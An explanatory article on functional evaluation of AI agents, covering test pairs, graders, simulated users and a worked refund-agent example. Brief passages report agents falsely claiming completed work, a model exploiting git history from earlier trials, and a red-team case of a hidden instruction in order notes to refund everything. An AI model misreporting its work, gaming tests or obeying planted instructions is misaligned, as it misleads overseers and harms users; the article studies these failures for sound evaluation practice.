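# Functional evaluations of AI agents: testing whether an agent does its intended task

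## What is a functional evaluation of an AI agent?

A functional evaluation tests whether an AI agent does the task its builders intended. The evaluator specifies the expected result in advance, gives the agent an input, and checks whether the agent achieved that result. Companies that build agents run these evaluations before a release, when they switch language models, and after changes that might have broken something. Repeating the test over many inputs gives a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeeded.

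An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over several steps. For example, a system that looks up a customer's order, reads the returns policy, issues a refund and writes to the customer is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers a question with a paragraph is not. The software around the model, called the agent harness, passes inputs to the model, runs the tool calls it produces, and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, stresses that a test of an agent always tests the model and harness together. The same model may therefore score differently in another harness.

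### One order, one test pair

For example, a shop might have a support agent that can look up and cancel orders. A tester prepares a copy of the shop's database in which one customer has two open, unshipped orders, one for a lamp and one for a chair. The customer messages the agent and asks it to cancel the lamp order. If the agent does its job, the database will show the lamp order's status as "cancelled", a refund for the lamp's price, and no change to the chair order.

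In this test pair, the message and the prepared database are the input and starting conditions, and the three facts about the database afterwards are the expectation. One attempt by the agent is a trial. Testing software records every message, tool call and tool result from the trial in a transcript. The condition of the database at the end is the final state. A grader then decides whether the trial met the expectation. Here the grader can be a short program that reads a few database fields. For other tasks, it is a person or another language model.

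An agent's transcript can disagree with the final state of the system it acts on. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the only thing that counts is whether the database contains a reservation. Likewise, the agent asked to cancel the lamp order fails if it confirms the cancellation while the order is still open. It also fails if it truthfully confirms the cancellation but has also cancelled the chair.

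A test suite is a set of these pairs that developers run together. The shop's suite would also cover address changes, late parcels and requests to cancel orders that have already shipped. Its developers would probably take many of these cases from support tickets. A benchmark is a published suite that researchers use to compare models or agents.

### What the method takes from software testing

Functional evaluation was used in software testing before it was applied to AI. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes *black box testing* as a method that examines what an application does without looking at its internal workings. The tester reads the specification, works out what the program should produce, and compares that with what it does produce. The teaching text *Black Box Testing* also calls this functional testing, and "functional" has the same sense in functional evaluation.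 The two names don't match perfectly, because ISTQB, a body that certifies software testers, also counts tests of non-functional properties, such as speed, as black-box tests if they come from the specification. The black-box approach is close to a necessity for language models, since nobody can tell from billions of numerical weights whether an agent will succeed in placing an order.

The two-part form of the test pair is just as old. In *The Art of Software Testing*, a textbook first published in 1979, Myers (2012) requires every test case to include a description of the input and a precise description of the correct output, because a tester who has not fixed the right answer beforehand tends to accept a plausible wrong one. Myers also wants testers to check whether the program did anything it should not have done. A payroll program that prints every correct paycheck but also prints a few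 for employees who don't exist is faulty. This is why the expectation includes the untouched chair order.

A functional evaluation requires somebody to know the right output. Testers call a means of telling correct behaviour from incorrect a test oracle, and the difficulty of getting one is the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker described it in a 1982 paper on "non-testable" programs, those for which no oracle exists or the correct output is too hard to work out in practice. Such programs are common because people often write programs to get answers they do not have. More than thirty years later, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed 694 publications on oracles and related work and still judged the automation of oracles less well solved than the automation of test inputs. They write that when no automatic oracle will do, the last resort is a person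 who knows what is informally expected of the program.

Barr and colleagues' definitions apply to agents almost unchanged. Let *a* be a record of what the tester did to the system and how the system responded. Let *G* be an ideal oracle that always gives the right verdict, and *D* the oracle the tester actually has, which here is the grader. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is correct, or *D(a) ⇒ G(a)*. A grader that is not sound gives false passes, marking a trial as a success although the agent did not do the task. *D* is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, or *G(a) ⇒ D(a)*. A grader that is not complete gives false failures, marking down trials in which the agent did do the task. Barr and colleagues add that an oracle cannot, in general, be both sound and complete. Some grading error is therefore normal, and the practical question is how much there is and whether it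 produces false passes or false failures.

### A unit test beside an agent test

The shop's software has an ordinary function that cancels an order when another part of the program passes it an order number. A developer would check it with a unit test, a few lines of code that create an order, call the function and assert that the order's status is now "cancelled". The agent test has the same three stages of setting up, acting and checking, but the tester can't make all the same assumptions.

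The unit test gives the same result every time, but the agent test may not, because language models produce their output partly by chance. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a user tells a home-automation agent that it is too dark to read, and the agent turns on the lights. Some weeks later, after the model's provider has updated it without notice, the agent sometimes responds to the same remark by turning on the lights and sometimes by asking whether the user would like the reading lamp on. Conventional software has a milder version of this problem, called a flaky test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code. Programmers try to eliminate flaky tests, but some variation is a normal part of how an agent works.

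Both replies in that story are also defensible, which raises a separate problem. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness in agents as often a range of acceptable results, whereas a unit test has a single correct result. The support agent may confirm the address first or last, with or without an apology. An expectation that demanded one exact reply would fail good work, though loosening it too far would let bad work through.

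Agent evaluations also differ from unit tests in how they treat side effects. A unit test usually replaces the real database with a stand-in so that nothing outside the function matters, whereas the agent's job is to change the database. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analysed recorded runs on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates airline and retail customer service, and separated steps that change the environment from steps that do not. Each additional deviation in an environment-changing step went with a fall in the odds of success of up to 92% on the airline tasks and up to 96% on the retail ones. A 92% fall in the odds would take an agent from an 80% chance of success (4 to 1) to about 24%. Hard tasks may well produce both more deviations and more failures, so the deviations may not account for the whole fall, although a wrong cancellation is harder to recover from than a wrong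 lookup.

The last difference is the specification, which for an agent often exists only in people's heads. For example, if the lamp was half of a two-for-one offer, it may be unclear whether cancelling it raises the price of the chair. Barr and colleagues remark that practitioners seldom write specifications even for ordinary software, but a programmer must at least settle such a question to write the code. The builder of an agent can leave it to the model without noticing. According to Anthropic, two engineers can read the same brief and interpret the edge cases differently, and writing the test pairs forces them to choose. The test pairs can also be wrong. On one flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the grader recorded a failure when the Claude model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better outcome than the test's author had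 foreseen.

### Is evaluation a kind of testing?

People who build agents disagree about what a functional evaluation is, and the disagreement affects how they judge the value of a score. Anthropic defines an evaluation as a test for an AI system. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, goes further and maps each part of an evaluation to a part of a software test: the benchmark's tasks are test cases, the agent is the system under test, and the scoring function is the oracle. If that is right, decades of methods for finding faults in tests also apply to agent evaluations, such as planting a known fault to see whether the tests detect it. Chen argues that evaluators adopted this structure without the methods, and that they never test the scoring function because they treat it as the definition of success.

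*Evals are not tests* (Panayotov, 2026) distinguishes evaluations from tests. A test checks that a requirement always holds, such as that the agent refuses every payment above a limit, and a failure shows what broke. An evaluation estimates how often the agent behaves as intended, so if the score falls, the team still has to find out why. Panayotov gives the example of an agent that writes findings for bank analysts, run fifty times on each of six cases. In 298 of the 300 outputs, every figure matches the record it cites. That is an excellent rate, but if the bank was promised that every figure would match, the agent has broken that promise twice. Panayotov would move anything that must always hold out of the model and into ordinary code, where a test can check it, and suspects that many teams measure what tends to happen because they never decided what must be true.

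Hasan and colleagues distinguish evaluation from testing differently. They define evaluation as assessing an agent's behaviour and performance, commonly on standard benchmarks, and testing as checking that a particular implementation meets its requirements and continues to meet them as the code changes. By these definitions, a suite that a product team reruns after every change looks much like testing, even if the team calls it an eval.

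Chen seems right about how an evaluation is made, and Panayotov about how to interpret its results. Like a unit test, the lamp pair has an input, an expected result and a verdict, and it can be badly written in all the same ways. But passing the lamp test once shows only that the agent succeeded that time, whereas passing a unit test once is nearly enough to show that the function works. A pass rate is the wrong measure where a single failure would be intolerable, whatever the evaluation is called.

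### From labelled datasets to product suites

Before agents, researchers mostly evaluated language software on labelled datasets. They collected, for example, thousands of film reviews that people had marked as positive or negative, trained a model on most of them, and measured its accuracy on the rest. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) argued that accuracy on held-out data often overestimates how good a model is, and proposed adapting behavioural testing from software engineering. Its CheckList method gives testers a grid of linguistic abilities and test types to fill with cases. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

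In 2023 OpenAI released Evals, an open-source framework with a public registry of tests. In the simplest format that OpenAI describes for it, each entry has an "input" and an "ideal" answer. The input might ask for the year in which Barack Obama first won the presidency; the ideal answer is 2008, and the grader looks for those digits in the reply. (A reply that mentioned 2008 in order to reject it would pass too.)

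Agents take actions, so checking a model's answers doesn't test all of what they do. Several benchmarks for agents came out in 2023, including AgentBench, GAIA and WebArena. WebArena has agents carry out tasks in a web browser. When a task changes data, such as by placing an order, WebArena checks the site's underlying data to confirm the change. In τ-bench, released in 2024, a language model plays the customer, and the benchmark compares the final database with the expected one.

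Companies now keep their own evaluation suites. Anthropic at first improved its coding agent, Claude Code, through feedback from employees and users. The team later added evaluations for narrow behaviors such as concision and file edits, and then for harder ones such as over-engineering. Descript, which makes video-editing software, built its suite to test whether its agent avoids breaking things, does what the user asked, and does it well. Evaluation tools also change. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it was winding down its hosted Evals product and pointed developers to Promptfoo, an open-source alternative. OpenAI's *Deprecations* list sets the shutdown for 30 November. Developers can transfer their test data, prompts and scoring criteria, but they have to check the recreated graders again.

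### Doing the job and resisting misuse

A functional evaluation tests whether an agent does its job for people who use it in the ordinary way. Whether someone can make the agent do harm is a separate question, usually tested by red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, also lists safety as a separate evaluation target from capabilities and behaviour.

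Functional evaluation and red-teaming can both use test pairs. In a red-team version of the lamp case, the message might come from a stranger who claims to be the customer's husband, or the order notes might contain a hidden instruction to refund everything. The expected result would be an unchanged database. Promptfoo can run both kinds of test, but they differ in how the inputs are chosen and what the score means. A functional tester chooses inputs that resemble normal traffic, and 99 passes in 100 may be very good. A red-teamer looks for the worst input available, and an attacker who finds one that works can send it repeatedly. The boundary is somewhat blurred because functional evaluation also covers harm that involves no attacker, such as the agent cancelling the chair by mistake or the extra paychecks in Myers's example.

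### What a pass rate takes for granted

Suppose the support agent passes 94 of 100 trials, and the shop's manager concludes that it handles customer requests well. That conclusion depends on three assumptions that the pass rate cannot confirm.

One assumption is that the pairs represent the intended task. Myers shows that nobody can try every input even to a small program, so every test suite covers only a selection of possible inputs. If the shop's developers wrote a hundred tidy requests about single orders, but real customers ask about three orders at once and give the wrong order number, then the 94% score applies only to the tidy requests. Hasan and colleagues make the same objection to benchmarks, since the top scorers may still do badly on small variations that the benchmark does not contain.

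The manager also assumes that the verdicts are right. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), another survey, treats checking the oracle as part of the testing problem, and Chen's audit shows why. The τ-bench scoring function loads the reference solution into the database for comparison and never restores the previous contents. This doesn't affect τ-bench's own runner, which takes its score early enough, but Chen's harness read the database again after each session and found the reference solution instead of the agent's work. When Chen replayed the recorded tool calls against a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first.

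Finally, the result has to be repeatable. Another hundred trials tomorrow should give roughly the same rate, though how close it comes depends on the number of trials and how much the agent varies. The agent should also stay the same. After a new prompt, a changed tool description or a silent update to the model, as in the story of the lights, the shop may be using an agent that nobody has tested.

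## How is a test pair written?

Whether an agent should refund an order depends on the customer's message, but also on when the order arrived, what the shop's policy allows, what the customer has already told the agent, and which tools the agent has. Whoever writes a test pair has to settle all of this before deciding what result to expect.

*CompoWorld* (2026), which describes a system for generating tasks across several software services, defines a task as x = (u, s₀, G, g, v). The instruction u is the input, and s₀ is the initial state. G records which services depend on which, so a task in a shop with a single database doesn't need it. The goal state g is a correct end result that the agent can reach, and the verifier v checks the outcome.

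### The parts of an input

The request is the message that starts the trial. Customers write less carefully than testers, so OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends covering typos, messages with several questions, and requests as short as the single word "returns".

A request can also give too much away by specifying a search that the agent should think of itself. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives an example of a weak task, which tells the agent to search the payment logs for a particular event and customer number. In the stronger version, a customer reports three charges for one purchase, and the agent has to find the relevant log entries and work out whether anyone else had the same problem.

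Some requests make sense only after earlier messages. In Salesforce's *Customize the Agent Test Spec*, a customer asks a retail agent, "When will my purchase arrive?" The tester supplies a conversation history in which the customer has already given an order number and the agent has identified the item. The agent then has to call the tool that predicts the arrival date. This is an easy way to test a late step in a conversation, but the tester has written the agent's earlier replies as well as the customer's messages, and the real agent might never have reached that step.

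The starting data are the records, files and settings that the agent will find, including the date, which is easy to forget. Princeton HAL, a university project that compares agents, keeps only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, according to its *Benchmark* page, partly because some of the others referred to dates that had since passed, which made the requested action impossible. The data must also be the same at the start of every trial. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic noticed that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history, a log of changes to the code, from earlier trials.

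The last part consists of the agent's tools and standing instructions. These usually stay the same across a suite, so the author records them once, but they still affect what counts as correct. If the shop removes the refund tool, the right response to a valid refund request may be to pass it to staff.

### Simulated users

A fixed script of customer messages often fails once the agent starts asking questions. *Why evaluate agents*, in the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), describes an agent that needs two pieces of information. The agent may ask for both at once or one at a time, and a script written for one case won't fit the other. Evaluators therefore often have a second language model play the user.

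The simulated user needs its own instructions. Google Cloud's *Simulate agent behavior* describes a hidden "conversation plan" that contains the user's goals and how the user should react to certain questions. Salesforce's *AI Agents Are Advancing Rapidly… Is Your Testing Strategy Keeping Up?* (2026) describes ready-made personas, such as a frustrated customer or a distracted user.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also gives the simulated user tools. In its telecom tasks, the user has a mock phone. When the agent suggests turning off airplane mode, for example, the simulated user calls a function that changes the phone's settings, and can then report what the phone shows. The simulated users had an error rate of 16% on these tasks (6% for critical errors), compared with 40% (12% for critical errors) on the retail tasks from τ-bench. The tasks differ in other ways, so the tools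 may not explain the whole improvement.

A simulated user who follows instructions perfectly can still behave unlike a real customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the user on 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same agent. The models were too cooperative, gave all their details at the start, and quietly changed course after the agent's mistakes instead of objecting. This made the tasks easier, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. The practical lesson for writing a test pair is to specify which facts the simulated user should hold back until the agent asks.

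### Two formats in use

In Salesforce's *Build Tests in Metadata API*, the tester enters the customer's message as an "utterance" and lists the expectations. The tester can also include a conversation history and context variables, such as the customer's language. For the sample utterance "Summarize the Global Media account", the tester expects a particular subagent (a part of the agent for one kind of request) to handle the message and call an action that finds the record by name. The reply should be concise and match the text "Summarization of the Global Media account". That text contains no facts about the account, so a fluent summary with the wrong figures might match it.

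Databricks, which sells data and AI software, describes its format in *Agent Evaluation input schema (MLflow 2)*. The tester pairs a request with either a full reference answer or a list of "expected facts", and Databricks recommends the list. A reply is correct if it contains the facts, however the agent phrases them. The tester should include only facts that a correct answer must have. If a customer asks how long the returns period is, for example, the fact might be "30 days from delivery". Adding a second fact about where to post the parcel would make a good short answer fail. Testers can also write guidelines, which Databricks suggests phrasing as what the response must do, must not do, or may do.

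Databricks now recommends a newer version, MLflow 3. In the company's *Evaluation dataset reference*, each record has one field for inputs and another for expectations, and the reserved names for facts, reference answers and guidelines remain. An optional "source" field shows whether the pair was written by a person, generated from a document, or taken from a recorded session with a real user. This is useful because pairs from different sources tend to contain different kinds of errors.

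Salesforce's format puts more weight on the agent's steps, while Databricks' format puts more weight on the agent's answer. A pair can also specify the final state, as in the lamp example. The best choice depends on the task.

### Where pairs come from

Anthropic advises teams to start with the checks they already do by hand before each release. Once the agent has users, the team can find more cases in the bug tracker and the support queue, and should begin with those that matter most to users. A bug report seldom makes a complete pair, because it shows what the agent did wrong but the test writer still has to decide what the agent should have done.

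Production logs are a good source of requests because they contain customers' own wording and odd combinations of problems. But the replies in them are the agent's, and may be wrong. If a tester copies a logged reply into the expectation, any mistake in it becomes the standard for later versions.

The same risk arises when developers save their own test conversations. ADK lets a developer chat with an agent, save the session as a test case and then edit the replies, which can be necessary when a reply contains a random result. In one of ADK's sample cases, the user asks the agent to roll a 19-sided die, and the reference reply is "I rolled a 17." ADK's default check requires a word similarity of 0.8 between the two replies. An agent that rolls a 12 and replies "I rolled a 12" matches three of the four words, so it scores 0.75 and fails. In another sample case, an intermediate message gives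 rolls of 5 and 3, but the final reply gives 4 and 7.

Domain experts can supply judgement that logs don't contain. At Anthropic, experts and product teams contribute most of the tasks, while a dedicated team maintains the software that runs them. Because product managers, salespeople and customer success managers are often closest to the users, the company also encourages them to add tasks using a coding agent.

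Language models are the quickest source of test pairs. Anthropic says its coding agent can explore a set of tools and produce dozens of prompts with matching responses. It advises that these pairs reflect real uses and realistic data. OpenAI also suggests using models to generate varied cases and edge cases, but tells developers to have human experts label them.

### When a model writes both halves

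Suppose a shop allows refunds for 30 days after delivery, and a model drafts a test pair in which a customer requests a refund on day 30. The model wrongly counts the delivery day as day 1, decides that the customer is a day late, and writes a refusal as the expected result. An agent running on the same model may well make the same mistake and pass, while an agent that counts correctly will fail. The score then measures agreement with the model that wrote the test, and asking that model to check its own answer may produce the same error.

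One partial safeguard is to run the task. Barres and colleagues built their telecom tasks from small components, each with three kinds of function. For example, an initialisation function turns on airplane mode, a solution function turns it off, and an assertion function checks that the phone has service. A program runs the initialisation and the solution, then confirms that every assertion holds. It also confirms that the problem remains until the whole solution has run, which rules out tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. The researchers generated 2,285 tasks from 15 groups of components and selected 114.

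In *CompoWorld*, a coding agent writes each task, but it must first solve the task in the environment and successfully use every tool involved.

Execution shows that an agent can reach the goal, but not that the goal is right. In the day-30 example, an agent can easily reach the wrongful refusal. Someone who knows the policy has to work out the expected result independently, and should do so before seeing the model's answer, as Myers advised for software tests.

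### Anthropic's rules for tasks

Anthropic's guide, published in January 2026, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A suite this small can detect the effects of changes to the agent early in development, when those effects are often large. Many teams put off evaluation because they think they need hundreds of tasks. The delay makes the tasks harder to write, because the team then has to reconstruct the success criteria from a live system instead of taking them from the product requirements.

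A test suite built from past failures can show whether old faults have returned, but its pass rate doesn't estimate how often customers get what they want. OpenAI warns against test data that don't reproduce the pattern of production traffic, and a list of past failures almost never does. A team that wants to measure both can label the pairs taken from failures and report their results separately.

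Anthropic's next rule is that two domain experts, working independently, should reach the same verdict on a task and be able to pass it themselves. If experts would disagree, an agent's result depends partly on which interpretation it happens to choose, which makes the pass rate noisier. For example, Cuadron and colleagues found retail tasks in τ-bench where the customer wants to "pay with the credit card" but has several cards on file. Two careful people could charge different cards, but the benchmark accepts only one final database state.

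The rule is harder to follow for open-ended work. In one task that Anthropic recommends in its guide to tools, the agent prepares an offer for a customer who wants to cancel and decides which offer would be most compelling. Two sales managers could easily disagree about that. To make the test fair, the test writer would have to give the agent a rule for choosing offers or grade only the parts with a definite answer, such as why the customer is leaving.

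The task description should also make clear everything the grader checks. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done through a computer's command line. A correct script could fail if the task description didn't specify where to save it but the grader checked only one location. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, found a worse problem in its own benchmark. The instructions for some tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one, so models that followed the instructions got lower marks than models that ignored them.

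A request can still be incomplete, because customers leave things out and an agent should know how to handle that. The author can leave the customer's message vague as long as the agent's instructions include a clear rule for dealing with the gap.

Each task should come with a reference solution, a result known to be correct that passes all the graders. It proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept a good result. Without one, a broken task can be mistaken for a hard one. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task is probably broken if a leading model fails it in all of 100 trials.

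A reference solution can itself be wrong, and the grader will then reject agents that do the task correctly. Cuadron and colleagues give two examples from τ-bench. In a shopping task, the policy allowed exchanges only for a different option of the same product, but the solution exchanged an item for an identical one. In an airline task, the policy allowed compensation for a delay only after the agent had changed or cancelled the reservation. The customer wanted neither, yet the solution included a $150 certificate. Princeton HAL also lists wrong passenger details and answers that contradicted the policy among its reasons for dropping tasks. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has incorporated a broad set of corrections from the community. Checking only that the grader accepts the solution would have missed all of these errors, so someone should also check the solution against the policy.

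### Cases where the agent should hold back

Anthropic's remaining rule is to test both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. Anthropic learned this while building evaluations for web search in Claude.ai. If the tests only cover questions that need a search, developers can raise the score by making the agent search for almost everything. The team therefore included questions that need a search, such as a request for the weather, and questions that the model should answer from its training, such as "who founded Apple?" The team revised both the prompts and the tests many times to find the right balance between searching too often and too rarely.

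Red Hat, a software company, gives a similar example in a July 2026 guide to testing agents. After an update, an agent passes all its unit tests but starts running a web search whenever someone says "Hello". The guide's test pairs the input "Hello" with an empty list of expected tools. Salesforce's samples include a similar test, in which a user asks a business agent for a pizza recipe and the agent should take no action.

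### Six pairs for a refund agent

Suppose the shop now builds a separate agent for refunds. It has three tools, which look up an order by its number, issue a refund, and open a ticket for a member of staff. Its instructions contain this policy:

- The shop refunds an order in full if the customer asks no later than 30 days after delivery. The day after delivery is day 1.
- If a valid refund is for more than $200, the agent opens a ticket and does not issue the refund. It opens tickets for no other reason.
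- If the customer has not given an order number, the agent asks for it.
- The agent tells the customer what it has done, or why it has refused.
- The agent answers general questions about refunds from this policy, without using a tool.

In every trial, the date is 31 March 2026 and a simulated customer is already signed in. The database contains all the orders below, each for a single item, and the test software restores it before each trial. The customer opens with the exact message in the table, agrees if the agent asks whether to go ahead, and gives other details only when asked.

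| Case | Customer's first message | Relevant order | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain case | "The kettle from order 1041 is too big for my kitchen. Can I get a refund?" | 1041: $60, delivered 20 March | One refund of $60 on order 1041; the reply confirms it |
| Boundary date | "Please refund order 1042." | 1042: $45, delivered 1 March | One refund of $45 on order 1042; the reply confirms it |
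| Refusal | "Please refund order 1043." | 1043: $45, delivered 28 February | No refund; the reply gives the 30-day limit as the reason |
| Missing order number | "I'd like a refund for my desk fan." | 1044: $80, delivered 15 March | The agent asks for the number, then issues one refund of $80 on order 1044 and confirms it |
| Escalation | "Please refund order 1045." | 1045: $480, delivered 25 March | One ticket for order 1045 and no refund; the reply explains that staff will handle it |
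| No tool | "How long do I have to ask for a refund?" | None | No tool calls; the reply gives the limit of 30 days after delivery |

All six pairs also require that nothing else in the database changes.

The boundary and refusal cases have the same price and almost the same message, but their delivery dates are one day apart, which puts order 1042 on day 30 and order 1043 on day 31. An agent that refunds every order will fail the refusal case, and an agent that is too strict about the deadline will fail the boundary case. Writing these pairs also exposed a gap in the policy. An earlier draft might have allowed refunds "within 30 days", and two experts could then have disagreed about whether the delivery day counts, which the policy's second sentence now specifies.

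The refusal shows why the expectation includes a reply. An agent that crashed on receiving the message would leave the database as it should be, so a grader that checked only the database would count the crash as a pass.

The case with the missing order number depends most on the simulated customer. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users tend to supply everything at the start, so the suite uses a fixed first message. Otherwise the customer might open with the order number, and the pair would become a second plain case.

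An agent that refunds any order whose number it has could pass four of the six pairs, failing only the refusal and the escalation. The shop should therefore look at which pairs fail as well as how many. Six pairs are also far too few to cover the job. These include no damaged goods, no customer who wants two refunds and no order that the shop has already refunded. Choosing enough different cases is a separate task.

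The pairs will also need maintenance. If the shop shortens its returns period to 14 days, the expectations in four of them will be wrong. Red Hat recommends making the agent's author responsible for the pairs and reviewing them whenever the tools, prompts or model change. For this agent, a change in the shop's policy should also trigger a review.

### Repairing a bad pair

Suppose a colleague adds a seventh pair. The customer has bought headphones twice, and the colleague has the cheaper pair in mind.

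| Part | First version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| First message | "I'd like a refund for the headphones I bought." | "I'd like a refund for the headphones in order 1047." |
| Starting data | Two headphone orders, $70 and $90, both delivered 10 March; no test date | Order 1047 for $70 and order 1048 for $90, both delivered 10 March; the date is 31 March |
| Expectation | A $70 refund; the reply contains "Your refund has been processed" | One refund of $70 on order 1047 and no other change to the database; the reply confirms the refund in any wording |

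Under the policy, an agent that receives the first message should ask for the order number. The colleague has not given the simulated customer a number, so the model playing the customer has to invent an answer, and the result of the trial depends on that answer. The repaired message identifies the order. The colleague could instead have kept the vague message and told the simulated customer which number to give, but the suite already has a pair like that.

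Because the date is missing, the first version works only until 9 April, which is day 30. From 10 April the policy requires a refusal, so an agent that correctly refuses will fail the test.

The original expectation is too strict about the reply and too loose about the database. No instruction tells the agent to use the words "Your refund has been processed", so an agent that writes "I've refunded your $70" fails despite doing the job. An agent that refunds both pairs of headphones and uses the expected sentence passes, because it did issue a $70 refund. Before adding the repaired pair to the suite, the colleague should run the grader to check that it accepts a reference solution that refunds only order 1047 and rejects a solution that refunds both orders.

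## Should the expectation describe the answer, the final state or the steps?

An expectation can describe the answer, the final state or the steps, and each misses some kinds of failure. Most of the refund agent's test pairs specify a reply and a final state, and a couple also restrict the steps, for example by ruling out tool calls.

An expectation that describes only the answer is enough when the agent's whole job is to find something out. If a customer asks how long the returns period lasts, the reply is all the customer gets. When the agent has to do something, its answer is much weaker evidence of success, because agents often report work they haven't finished. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested agents on simulated cases in which they help a patient get care, for example by arranging a new walker. Of the 717 final reports that clearly claimed the case was complete,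 233 (32%) came from trials in which the agent had not achieved everything the case required.

The final state shows whether the action happened and whether the agent changed anything it should have left alone. It doesn't show what the agent read or whether it checked anything before acting. An agent that guesses correctly leaves the database in the same state as one that looks up the facts. The transcript shows the difference, but to grade it the test writer has to know which steps were necessary, and that is often harder than knowing the right result.

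### Comparing the final state

τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), relies mainly on the final state. In one retail task, the simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow only one return or exchange per order. The customer therefore prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. The grading works as follows:

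1. The author of the task records the tool calls that should change the database, and the agent never sees them. Here there is only one, which returns the water bottle and names the credit card for the refund.
2. The agent talks to the simulated customer and calls tools. Some tools only read the database, while others change it.
3. When the customer ends the conversation, the benchmark compares the agent's database with the one that the author's calls produce. The two must be identical.
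4. The benchmark also searches the agent's messages for the facts that the customer asked for, in this case "54.04" and "41.64".
5. Each check scores 1 or 0, and the benchmark multiplies the two scores. The agent passes only if both are 1.

The agent can look up anything in any order, because reading leaves the database unchanged. But comparing the final database with the expected one is fair only if a single outcome is correct. Yao and colleagues revised the customers' instructions until they could find no ambiguity. They ran an agent more than 40 times on each retail task and inspected every task with a low success rate. They acknowledge that a pass doesn't guarantee proper service, since the agent might break the shop's policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

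Programmers can fix the same bug in many ways, so Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, tested how the code behaves instead of requiring an identical result. They collected 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, each with the fix that the project had accepted and the tests that came with it. They ran the tests before and after applying the fix and kept two kinds. Tests that failed before the fix and passed after it show whether a new attempt solves the problem, and tests that passed both times show whether existing features still work.

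To grade a model's attempt, the benchmark restores the original code, installs it, adds the tests, applies the model's changes and runs the tests. The attempt must pass every test, including those that must start passing and those that must keep passing, and a test with no result counts as a failure. Each problem has at least one test that must start passing, and the median problem has 51 others that check existing features. For example, a model might stop a form from rejecting valid dates by making it accept any text. This change would pass the tests that must start passing, but should fail a test that must keep passing, such as one that checks that the form rejects 31 February.

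Jimenez and colleagues also dropped problems whose tests call functions that the original fix had introduced. A model can't predict the name a programmer chose for a new function, so it could solve the problem and still fail the tests.

An exact comparison catches every unwanted change to the database, including ones nobody thought of, but it rejects any good outcome that the author did not expect. Behavioural tests accept any fix that works, but they miss damage that no test covers. The exact comparison suits most of the refund pairs because the policy allows only one outcome, although the grader must ignore fields that differ in every trial, such as the time of the refund.

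### Matching tool calls

To check steps, the test author lists the tool calls the agent should make, and the grader looks for them in the transcript. Exact matching requires the same calls in the same order, with no others. In-order matching requires the same order but allows other calls anywhere in the transcript. Any-order matching only requires each listed call to appear somewhere.

The grader can also compare arguments, the values that the agent passes to a tool, such as an order number. If it compares only the tools' names, a refund on the wrong order counts as a match. But if every argument has to match exactly, the grader will reject a reasonable description of why the customer wants a refund because its wording differs from the expected one. The evaluation's author therefore has to decide how closely each argument must match. For example, a sample refund evaluation from Anthropic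 accepts any refund amount up to $100.

In the plain refund case, a customer asks for a refund on the kettle from order 1041. Suppose the refund tool needs only the order number and pays back the full price. In one trial, the agent issues the refund at once, then looks up the order to find the amount, and replies that it has refunded $60. The case's author expected the agent to look up the order before issuing the refund.

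| Expectation | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: the reply confirms a $60 refund | Pass | The reply gives the right amount |
| Final state: one $60 refund on order 1041 and no other change | Pass | The database is as expected |
| Steps, any order | Pass | Both calls appear, with the right order number |
| Steps, in order | Fail | The refund came before the lookup |
| Steps, exact | Fail | The refund came before the lookup |

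This agent paid out before checking when the kettle had arrived, and the order qualified only by luck. A more careful agent might look up the order, refund it, and look it up again to confirm that the refund went through. In-order matching would pass this trial, but exact matching would fail it because of the extra lookup.

Checking the final state can also catch the hasty agent if the suite includes a suitable pair. Order 1043 is one day past the deadline, so an agent that refunds first and checks afterwards will leave a refund that shouldn't exist. When a step is meant to decide what to do, the author can often test it with a pair in which skipping the step leads to the wrong result. This doesn't help when the step itself does the harm, such as opening a private file that the agent had no reason to read.

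### Why a fixed list of steps is a poor test

A list of steps often describes only one way of doing the job. Anthropic recommends grading what the agent produced instead of the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's author did not foresee. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which is about testing agents that converse and use tools, also notes that many routes may be correct if they lead to the target state.

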